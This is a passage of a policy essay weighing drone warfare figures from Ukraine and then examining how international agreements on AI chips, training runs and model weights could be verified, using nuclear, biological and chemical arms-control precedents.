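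Ferguson also says that drones cause 70% to 80% of Russian casualties, a range that the newsletter article *Autonomous Systems Wage War* attributes to commanders. More recent Ukrainian figures suggest a larger share. Ukraine's defence ministry says that Ukrainian drones killed or wounded about 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and 25 October 2026, including 30,548 in May, according to Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* ("Kyiv's Tally after the Drone Attacks of 2026"). If Russia was losing 35,000 soldiers a month in all, as Ferguson says, drones accounted for about 87% of its losses in May.

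The ministry checks strikes against video, which is better evidence than most armies offer. But units earn points for confirmed hits, which they can exchange for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as possible, and there seems to be no independent count. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's figure of over 95%, which is a share of strikes and is easy to confuse with a share of casualties.

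### How much of the flying does AI do?

Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, but only about 10,000 of them, or 0.5 per cent, definitely used AI guidance, according to a study that Breaking Defense (2025) described. Human pilots flew the vast majority all the way to the target.

AI guidance usually takes over only at the end of a flight. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, reports this became common on short-range first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025 and spread to medium-range drones in 2026.

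Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of drone strikes that AI now guides. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's defence ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it doesn't give the starting number. If the total number of strikes stayed the same, a tenfold increase could have raised AI's share from 0.5% to 5%, or from 5% to half. McAuliffe wrote in *Lethal algorithms* in September that reports still suggested AI guided a small percentage of the millions of drones both sides had used.

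The technology works under test conditions. The ministry asked seven companies to fly a drone two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six succeeded in at least two of three attempts.

Drones that choose their own targets are much rarer. McAuliffe reports that Russia has used one model, the V2U, since early 2025, and that versions recovered late that year had no equipment for contacting an operator. Ukraine may have tested such drones against soldiers near Chasiv Yar in 2024, but Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats this as unconfirmed. Many long-range drones also fly without a pilot, but they follow pre-programmed routes, as cruise missiles have for decades.

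The casualty figures are therefore mostly evidence about cheap drones and human pilots. They do little to support Ferguson's prediction about data centres, because a guidance module is little more than a camera and a chip, and its software needs a tiny fraction of the computing power that a frontier model does. AI may matter more away from the front. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American research institute CSIS, finds that AI greatly improves the analysis of drone footage but rarely handles the whole process of finding, choosing and attacking a target.

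Better guidance could help both small and large forces, because it replaces some of the pilot's skill. A small group might have no trained pilots. The US Army is receiving drones faster than it can train soldiers to fly them, according to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* (2026).

### One strike on the airbases, and a war every day

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with small drones it had smuggled nearby in trucks. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft and that some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal, according to the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* ("Ukrainian Drones Now Finish the Attack Themselves after Losing Signal"). American officials gave Reuters a lower estimate of up to 20 hit, about ten of them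 destroyed. Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own operator, and took just over 18 months to prepare.

Ukraine has not published the cost. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* gives a planned price of $5,000 per drone for the first American batch. At that price, 117 drones would cost $585,000. Russia no longer makes some of the bombers the drones hit. But Ukraine also needed an intelligence service that could move people and explosives around an enemy country for a year and a half without getting caught, and such a service is much harder to build up than a supply of drones.

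| | Airbase strike, June 2025 | Drone war at the front, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | A state security service and about 117 drone operators | Pilots and crews along the whole front, and the staff of more than 500 companies |
| Money | Probably under $1 million for the drones; total cost unpublished | About €30 billion for the year's drones |
| Parts | Small drones, explosives and trucks | A constant supply of motors, batteries, chips and satellite links |
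| Time | About 18 months of preparation for one day | Four years of growth, then fighting every day |
| Reported result | 41 aircraft hit, by Ukraine's count; up to 20, by the American one | About 180,000 targets hit in May, but a largely static front |

Drones at the front are cheap individually, but the army uses them up at an extraordinary rate. In September 2025 they hit 66,500 Russian targets, according to Ukrinform's *Over 66,000 enemy targets in September*. Ferguson's figure for May 2026 is 180,000. If Ukraine makes ten million drones a year, or about 830,000 a month, it built between four and five for every target it hit that month, and 27 for every Russian soldier it counted as killed or wounded. (Many of those drones do other work, such as reconnaissance or shooting down Russian drones.)

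Ukraine's drone factories also needed funding before they made money. The manufacturers lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in the first year of the invasion and were profitable by 2023, with help from state grants and defence ministry orders, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2025).

The dispersed parts Ferguson describes are easy to buy in small numbers, but a few countries make most of them. Roblin says both Ukraine and Russia build their millions of drones from cheap, mass-produced Chinese components. The electronics that run AI on Russian drones come largely from American companies. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 such components in recovered drones and traced more than half to firms based in the United States and less than 9% to Chinese firms. Russia obtained them despite sanctions, which supports Ferguson's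 view that export controls can be evaded. But a buyer of ten million motors still depends on Chinese factories continuing to sell.

Communications can be an even narrower bottleneck. In November 2026 Starshield, a satellite service that SpaceX runs for governments, restricted the speed at which its terminals could work across Ukraine and along the front. Kryzhanivska writes that after three days, all missions that relied on Starshield had reportedly failed.

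Despite this effort, the front was still largely static in November, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (2026). Ferguson is right that drones have helped stop a much larger army, but they have not enabled Ukraine to drive it out.

### Serious damage once, or a war won

A terrorist group may need only one success, so the airbase strike is more relevant to it than the fighting at the front. The drones took off near their targets, which left Russian air defences little time to react. An attacker without surprise needs many drones. In one week of autumn 2026, Russia launched 7,947 short-range drones and Ukraine, by its own count, stopped 7,225 of them, or 91%, leaving 722 (UA.News, *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet" drones*). If each drone's chances were independent, a group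 with ten drones would have a 61% chance of getting at least one past defences that stop 91%, but one small warhead would rarely matter to an army.

Most civilian sites have no such defences, so a small group could kill people with very few drones. AI guidance would make that easier for an unskilled pilot, but it would not supply explosives or help a group stay hidden for 18 months. Each drone needs its own explosives, so the harm would probably be closer to that of a truck bomb than to that of a nuclear weapon or a contagious virus.

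A smaller state can get more from drones as long as somebody keeps it supplied. Ukraine has about 40 million people and a strong engineering industry, but still relies heavily on European money. In October 2026 it had €15.4 billion of EU defence support left to use by the end of the year, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). Even an armed group without factories can fight a long drone war with outside supplies. In Sudan, both the army and the rebel Rapid Support Forces have used drones to take important ground. Steve Feldstein said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that the rebels captured the city of El Fasher partly through relentless bombing by military-grade Chinese drones.

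A long war therefore requires factories, at home or in a friendly country, but they don't determine who wins. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", in which the side whose military makes the best use of AI will do better. Ferguson, too, says that organisation may matter most. Shephard Media's *Pentagon's bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* (2026) reports that when the Pentagon tested reusable bomber drones in November 2026, six of the eight qualifying companies were Ukrainian. Ukraine is poorer than the United States, but it had four years of practice and was ahead in at least one kind of drone.

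A limit on American and Chinese drone numbers would make sense only against a sustained campaign, because no realistic limit would prevent an attack with 117 drones. A few thousand hidden drones would hardly change a war that used up millions, just as a few hidden missiles mattered little in 1972. But drones would be far harder to count than silos, because hundreds of companies can make them and civilian models are easy to convert.

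That matters to great powers because some of the aircraft at those Russian bases were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. If a terrorist group or a third country damaged American or Chinese nuclear forces in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan, the victim might well blame its main rival. A working hotline could help at that point, though a cap on drones would not.

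## What could an AI agreement verify?

AI chips should be easier to count than drones. The chips that train frontier models come from a handful of factories, and most sit in buildings that satellites can photograph. Researchers who study limits on AI therefore usually start with the chips, and they borrow heavily from half a century of checking nuclear agreements. Baker (2023) reviewed that record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, working mostly as a contractor for OpenAI. Baker concludes that the main difficulties of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than ones nuclear negotiators overcame, but only if governments first work out how to inspect chips without exposing secrets and start a modest inspection system that they can strengthen later.

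### How inspectors check nuclear agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union verified the missile ceilings of 1972 with satellites and other remote sensors. Later treaties added an exchange of data, in which each side told the other how many missiles it kept at each base. Such lists are useful even when a government lies, because inspectors can disprove the figure for a base by visiting it. If Russia declared only a total, American inspectors would have to find most of the missiles to disprove it.

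Counting rules settle how to treat things that neither side can see directly, such as the number of warheads on a missile. Under SALT II, each side inferred the other's number from flight tests, but New START let inspectors check in person. The host country opened the front end of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without learning how they were built.

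The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't turn their reactor fuel into bombs. Its main method is material accounting, in which each plant's operator records how much uranium and plutonium arrives, leaves and remains. Inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They leave seals and cameras so they don't have to recount everything on the next visit. They return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could make a bomb from the material.

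Random sampling keeps this work manageable. Suppose a store has 10,000 containers and a government has secretly emptied 100 of them. An inspector who opens 230 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99²³⁰, or about 10%. The IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear materials.

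### What the inspectors missed

As far as Baker could establish, no country has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under the IAEA's full safeguards. Governments that wanted a bomb, including those of Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, built secret plants instead. The agency missed these because negotiators had designed its original rules for declared plants. Part of Iraq's secret programme was in buildings next to ones the inspectors visited, and other countries learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

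That failure led to the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask for access to almost any location in a country at short notice. They still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

Baker finds that the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but few governments have seriously tested those systems. Iran is the only country that Baker counts as having pursued a weapons programme with an Additional Protocol in force, and Iran denies having had such a programme. Baker also acknowledges that the record would not include a violation that was kept perfectly secret. For 2021, the IAEA reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with the stronger agreements had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

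An AI agreement would probably have the same problem. Checking the sites a government declares is easier than finding the ones it doesn't, and the serious failures are likely to involve undeclared sites.

### How chips differ from uranium

Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, and enrichment releases tiny particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Chips leave no comparable trace, but their supply is easier to track because the most advanced ones come from very few factories, while uranium is mined in many countries.

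Baker sketches a register that would use this bottleneck. Every AI chip would have a unique number, which inspectors would record at the factory. They would track each chip to a declared data centre, then pick numbers at random and ask the operator to show them those chips. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for uranium. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips were missing, checking 230 would reveal the loss about 90% of the time.

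The cost of inspection looks bearable. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and in 2022 it had roughly $150 million for verification. Baker found estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres in the world, only some of which had the best AI chips. Those estimates predate the current building boom, but inspectors would visit sites rather than individual chips, and a treaty could cap the number of sites.

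The greater difficulty is finding out what a chip is doing. Uranium enriched to 90% has few uses apart from bombs and naval reactors, whereas a chip looks the same whether it is forecasting the weather or training a dangerous model. A government can also misuse a chip without moving it, which it cannot do with uranium. Inspectors would therefore have to account for each chip and the hours it worked. Baker concedes that nuclear verification offers no obvious precedent for this.

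Small errors in accounting for chip use matter a great deal. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for that total only to within 5%, as many as 3.6 million chip-hours could go unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, those hours amount to 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as Epoch AI estimates it took to train Kimi K2.5.

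### Six layers of checks

Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, described what a full verification system might look like. Inspectors would have to establish that the operator has described its declared computing truthfully, that this computing follows the rules, that the declared chips have not been used for anything else, and that the operator has no large stock of chips elsewhere. A government that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If they have a 90% chance of catching misuse at declared sites but a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, the government will build the hidden site, and the chance of catching it will be 20%.

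Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. The first is in the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could make the chip keep a signed record of the code, data and model used in each job. Confidential computing lets an inspector run a test on a model and get the result without seeing the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried an early version of this kind of test, for safety, with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

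Today's chips are probably not secure enough to verify an agreement between hostile governments. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security features of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

The next two layers avoid this problem by putting separate devices around the chips. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with what the declared job should produce. Sensors would measure things such as power use, while a small computing centre that both sides trust would repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared training to see whether they gave the same result. Engineers could add some of these devices to existing data centres, but first somebody has to design them, and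 both governments have to be satisfied that they contain nothing hidden.

The other three layers are protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They rely on people and need little new technology. The best-known nuclear whistleblower, the Israeli technician Mordechai Vanunu, gave photographs of the Dimona nuclear site to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison, which explains why Baker and colleagues want the channels to include protection from the state.

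Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a big training project than a small team running a finished model, because more people know about the project. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 63% if 200 people know, and about 5% if ten do. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, when in reality they influence one another.

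Several mediocre layers could add up to a good system. If each of the six had a 30% chance of detecting a violation and they were independent, together they would detect it 88% of the time. Real layers would not be independent, since a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower channel.

### Which tools are ready?

Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar view in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They say that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of development, even though they wrote for MIRI, which has a reason to hope that verification is possible.

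| Nuclear method | Counterpart for AI | State of the tools in 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Finding large data centres | Usable, but poor at finding small or scattered sites |
| Data exchange | Lists of sites, chips and owners | Governments could begin at once |
| Counting rules | Limits on chips or training compute | Usable, but in need of frequent revision |
| On-site inspection | Counting chips, checking numbers, installing cameras | Usable wherever a government grants access |
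| Material accounting | Accounting for what the chips computed | Needs new devices, software and trusted test sites |
| Interviews and informants | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Usable, with uncertain results |

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Covert sites may be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at training one model across several locations, so a search for a single giant building could miss the project.

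They also argue that access can often make up for missing technology. For instance, a government that can't verify a chip's location remotely can send someone to look. Access helps more with counting chips than with checking computation, because a person standing beside a rack can't tell what the chips in it are doing. They thought one device, which would sit beside each chip and check its work, could be ready for existing hardware in less than two years. According to both surveys, governments that signed an agreement tomorrow could count chips well before they could check what the chips had computed.

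### How much detection is enough?

No inspection system catches everything, and a simple model helps show how much it needs to catch. In the model, two governments have agreed to restrain their AI programmes. Each year, a government gets *R* if both keep the agreement and *T* if it cheats while the other complies. If the other side detects the cheating, the agreement ends and both race openly from then on, each getting *P* a year. A government values next year's payoff at *d* times this year's, so one with a *d* of 0.9 is fairly patient. The chance of detecting cheating in any one year is *q*.

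Cheating for a year gains T − R. Getting caught costs R − P in every later year, and those losses are worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Restraint holds if *q* times that loss is at least as large as the gain, which means

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P)).

Let R be 3, T be 5, P be 1 and *d* be 0.9. A party gains 2 from a year of cheating and loses 18 if it is caught, so *q* has to be only 2/18, or about 0.11. Inspectors could therefore deter cheating with a one-in-nine chance of catching a violation each year.

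Now suppose cheating could produce a decisive lead, so that T is 30. The gain from cheating is then 27, while the loss from getting caught is still 18. The required *q* is therefore 1.5, but a probability can't be higher than 1. Even a government certain of getting caught at the end of the year would do better to cheat, so no inspection would be enough to deter it.

| Payoff from cheating (T) | Required *q* if the government is patient (*d* = 0.9) | Required *q* if it is less patient (*d* = 0.7) |
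|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.39 | No inspection suffices |
| 21 | 1 | No inspection suffices |
| 30 | No inspection suffices | No inspection suffices |

Impatience undermines an agreement almost as much as the temptation to cheat does. A leader who expects to lose office next year, or who thinks the AI race will be over within three years, has little reason to care about losing decades of cooperation.

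In the model, the other side complies until it detects cheating and then races from then on. A real government might forgive a small violation, which would make cheating less risky and raise the *q* that inspectors need. The model also leaves out false alarms. If inspectors had a 5% chance each year of accusing an innocent government, and the first accusation ended the agreement, it would last 20 years on average even if nobody cheated. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps instead, from a request for clarification to a temporary shutdown of the data centre in question.

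A *q* of 0.11 also means that a persistent cheat would go nine years, on average, before getting caught. That would be much too slow if one training run of a few months could settle the competition, but T would then be far above 5 and the 0.11 figure wouldn't apply.

The IAEA's 90% would be enough to deter a patient government from cheating for any T up to about 19. But that figure is for material at declared plants, and nobody has a reliable figure for hidden ones. Deterring cheating on an AI agreement therefore depends less on the inspectors than on whether AI's value rises steadily with its quality, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, or a secret lead could be decisive.

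### Would inspections help spies?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Each side needs to see enough to be sure the other isn't cheating, but what it sees may also help it attack. If any inspection thorough enough to rule out cheating would also make an attack easier, the two sides won't sign, even if both would prefer a limit. The Baruch Plan ran into this difficulty in 1946. By 1972, each side could photograph the other's silos without gaining the ability to win a war.

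AI makes the trade-off worse in one respect, because inspectors would be working close to weights that a spy could copy.

Charles Ferguson, who considers reliable verification nearly impossible, expects inspections to encourage both sides to spy and to develop cyberweapons. The spying has a precedent that he doesn't mention. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

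The IAEA's record is more reassuring. In 1998 it reported no substantiated leak of inspection data since 1970, though it was assessing itself. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and let foreign inspectors stand close to their missiles. The locations of data centres seem less sensitive than that, and outsiders already publish many of them. But if governments are also threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, an official list would help the saboteurs. Baker and colleagues suggest deterrence and shielding, but Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that shielding would upset the balance.

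The best technical reply to Ferguson is to limit how much information an inspection can release. Inspectors would run their tests on a computer that sends out only a verdict, and the host would control its connections. If each inspection could release 1,000 bits, about as much as a couple of short sentences, stealing a one-terabyte file of weights (eight trillion bits) this way would take eight billion inspections. The limit would protect the weights well, but it would protect an important research idea less well, since a good idea may fit into a couple of sentences.

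To detect falsified records, inspectors could check the account of a training run against the number of chips, the power they used and the results of repeating parts of the work. This would work in principle, but it relies on devices that engineers have yet to build or test against a determined government. At present, it is fair to call verifying what a rival's software does "nearly impossible", but the phrase exaggerates the difficulty of counting the chips in a large data centre.

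Ferguson also says that neither Washington nor Beijing will accept limits in a race for superintelligence, especially while other countries and companies pursue it too. This is his more persuasive argument, and it has little to do with espionage. In the model's terms, he is saying that T is very high, and better inspections can't change T.

### Large training runs

Large training runs are the most promising thing to limit, because they need many chips for months and involve a lot of people, but negotiators would have to choose their thresholds carefully. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button", mentions two thresholds common in regulatory proposals, 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster of that speed has about 100,000 H100s and could reach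 the training limit in roughly three days, while a cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach it in 289 days. A treaty that inspected only clusters above the speed threshold would therefore miss many smaller ones that could exceed the training limit.

Baker and colleagues set their scope much lower, at thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Running 5,000 H100s for three months comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the two parts of that definition are consistent. But any fixed limit will go out of date as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computing than before.

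Scher and Thiergart propose a cheaper check on data centres that are supposed to serve customers rather than train models. Chips training a large model must constantly exchange updates that can run to terabytes, whereas a written answer takes up a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer questions efficiently, but the groups could not easily combine for a large training run. This would require physical inspections and small changes to existing equipment, but nobody would have to see any code. The check would become less effective if methods of training on scattered chips improved.

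The parties must also agree on when a limit should end. Finke considers a cap on training compute agreed between China and the members of NATO, and finds that none of the comparable treaties sets conditions for ending it altogether. An accurate condition would depend on whether AI had become safer, but governments might argue endlessly over that. A fixed date would avoid the dispute, but it may arrive before the danger has fallen, and developers would spend the last months preparing to race. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for developing AI safely.

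Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. A government that can leave openly has less reason to cheat. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about five months on 100,000 chips, so a country that kept the rules until its notice ran out would give the others about nine months' warning before it had a finished model.

### Large deployments

A deployment that uses thousands of chips is also big enough to inspect, whether it serves the public or runs 100,000 agents for a cyber command. But it would be harder to check than training, because a finished model can run in many places at once. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors would have to know about every copy. They suggest keeping the weights inside a closely monitored data centre, secure enough that no one could remove them.

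Narrow claims are easier to verify. A company can show that a particular model passed a safety test and that the same model is now answering customers' questions. Proving that the company has no other model in use is much harder, because it would have to account for every large cluster it controls. The AI Security Institute or its Chinese counterpart could start by testing the narrower claim, using confidential computing so that neither side had to hand over its model.

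The value of such a rule would depend on how well the tests detect danger. Scher and Thiergart call the science of evaluating models immature, so inspectors might prove that a model had passed a test even though the test had missed the danger.

### Small-scale use

Almost none of these methods would work against someone running a model on eight chips. Counting every small server, and perhaps every gaming computer, would take far more intrusive inspections than any nuclear treaty has required. Power sensors and sampling could not distinguish such a small violation from ordinary error, and only one person might know about it.

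Baker and colleagues see two possible exceptions. Security features in the chips or taps on their connections might eventually confirm that a closed frontier model ran only on approved hardware. Neither would help with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded onto ordinary machines.

For this reason, they don't expect verification to permanently prevent any particular ability from spreading. They think it could oversee the newest models long enough for governments to understand them and prepare defences before cheaper versions spread. Such an agreement would give governments more time to guard against hackers and terrorists, but its inspectors would not find them.

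## How can rivals restrain weapons that need no large plant?

Inspectors who count chips in data centres will not find a hacker running a downloaded model on a single server. Governments have to keep dangerous models and materials away from such people, or limit the harm they can do. The United States and the Soviet Union faced an easier version of this problem in the 1960s, when several more countries were becoming able to build a nuclear bomb. They could restrict uranium and plutonium, which very few countries could process. Biological and chemical weapons were harder to restrict, because a government can make them in an ordinary-looking laboratory or factory.

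### Why two rivals wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help anyone else to get them. All other members promise never to acquire the bomb, and they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In return they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members also gain some assurance that their neighbours won't build a bomb. West Germany and Japan could also rely on American nuclear protection.

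Moscow's greatest fear was a West German bomb. In the early 1960s the United States had proposed a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with mixed crews, which would have given West Germans a share in nuclear weapons. Agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty became much easier once Washington dropped the idea. China's first nuclear test in 1964 alarmed American officials, who expected other countries to follow. Washington and Moscow both feared that a smaller nuclear power might drag them into a war. In August 1967, while American troops were fighting a North Vietnamese army that the Soviet Union supplied, the two governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty.

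Neither superpower had to trust the other much, because one that secretly helped an ally build a bomb would have endangered itself. Moscow had learned this from helping China until 1959.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not bind countries that stayed out. In 1974 India, which had not signed, tested a device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then began to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Since 1992 its members have generally refused major nuclear exports to any non-nuclear state that doesn't accept inspections of all its nuclear material. They made an exception for India in 2008 at the urging of the United States, so a country that is important enough can sometimes keep its bombs and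 still import nuclear technology.

### Who would join a regime for dangerous models?

Ferguson wants Washington and Beijing to keep "Mythos-level models" from spreading, but he describes the regime for doing this in one sentence and does not explain what other countries would get from it. The regime could start with few members. He counts only one real European developer, the French company Mistral, and its best model was 114th on the leaderboard he consulted. The regime would also need the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which supply chips or the machines and memory for them. But a frontier model's abilities cost far less to reproduce a year later, so within a few years the regime would have to include dozens of countries.

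Those countries would want something in return for promising not to publish or leak dangerous models. The closest equivalent to civilian nuclear technology would be guaranteed online access to the best models, along with licensed chips and early warning of software flaws. Countries that stayed out would get none of these. The nuclear powers' promise to disarm has no obvious equivalent, unless the two leading powers also accepted limits on their own models.

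Hendrycks and colleagues focus on terrorists and small pariah states, and they want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each buyer and have to report every resale, and officials would confirm that worn-out chips were destroyed. Timing a chip's replies to a server at a known location could also help to verify where the chip is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but could not speed it up. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless the supplier renewed their authorisation.

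This would make it harder for a pariah state to assemble thousands of chips, but it would do less to stop a gang that needs eight, especially since millions of advanced chips are already in use.

The three think that if the United States treated chips like fissile material, China might do the same, just as Washington and Moscow both wanted Russian uranium kept safe. But Washington was not trying to deprive Russia of uranium, whereas it is trying to restrict China's access to advanced chips. On 16 November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States issued rules to stop China from using advanced American chips remotely (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026).

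On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published their own draft controls, which would require a licence to export the weights of certain models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need a licence if it met any one of three thresholds: training with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on various measures. The draft exempts weights that are already public. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft also exempts use through websites and apps. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

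No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the computing threshold, though four exceed the size threshold of two trillion parameters. Both thresholds could miss many capable models. Kimi K2.5 roughly matches Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, but it needed only about 6% of the threshold's computing and has about one trillion parameters. Only the vague top-ten rule could apply to a new model like it. Developers can also keep a model just under the size threshold, or publish it before the rules take effect.

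If Beijing adopts the draft and applies it strictly, it could do more to slow the spread of near-frontier weights than anything Washington has done, because Chinese companies publish so many of them. But in ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. Officials with that aim might approve a dangerous model that contained no trade secrets.

Neither government can do much about a model that is already public. When India tested its nuclear device, the plutonium stayed in India, but people in every country can download published weights on the same day. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Governments would have to apply the controls before publication or to something other than the weights,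 such as the chips needed to run thousands of copies.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that non-proliferation only gives countries time to prepare. Horowitz and Kahn, who reject the nuclear model, also say that export controls give a country limited time before others catch up, and that what matters is how the country uses it. They add that controls encourage competitors to develop substitutes, which would shorten that time.

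### What governments did about germs, gas and terrorists

Three later agreements deal with weapons that don't need a conspicuous plant, or with people who don't run a country.

| Agreement | How anyone checks | Main achievement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | International inspectors check nuclear material | Nine nuclear powers today, far fewer than people feared | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
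| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspections | No government now admits to having such weapons | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Routine inspections; challenge inspections on request | Members destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared agents | Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| UN Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 | Governments report on their own laws | Many countries passed new laws and export controls | Enforcement varies widely |

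The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Richard Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons could give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

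Soon after signing, the Soviet Union expanded its programme under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

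The Soviet biological weapons programme complicates the argument from industrial scale. Satellites could photograph its large plants, but a factory that grows bacteria for a weapon looks much like one that grows them for a vaccine. A building's size helps an inspector only if the building has no innocent use, and a data centre has many.

Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials said it would fail to catch cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. Even without inspections, the convention made biological weapons disreputable and obliged members to ban them at home, so police in those countries could act against a private laboratory.

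The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter. Its inspectors make more than 200 routine visits to chemical companies in a normal year. They also watched members destroy their declared stockpiles, and the United States finished destroying its own in 2023. Members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside the convention, which gives governments a commercial reason to join. An AI regime could similarly restrict non-members' access to chips and models.

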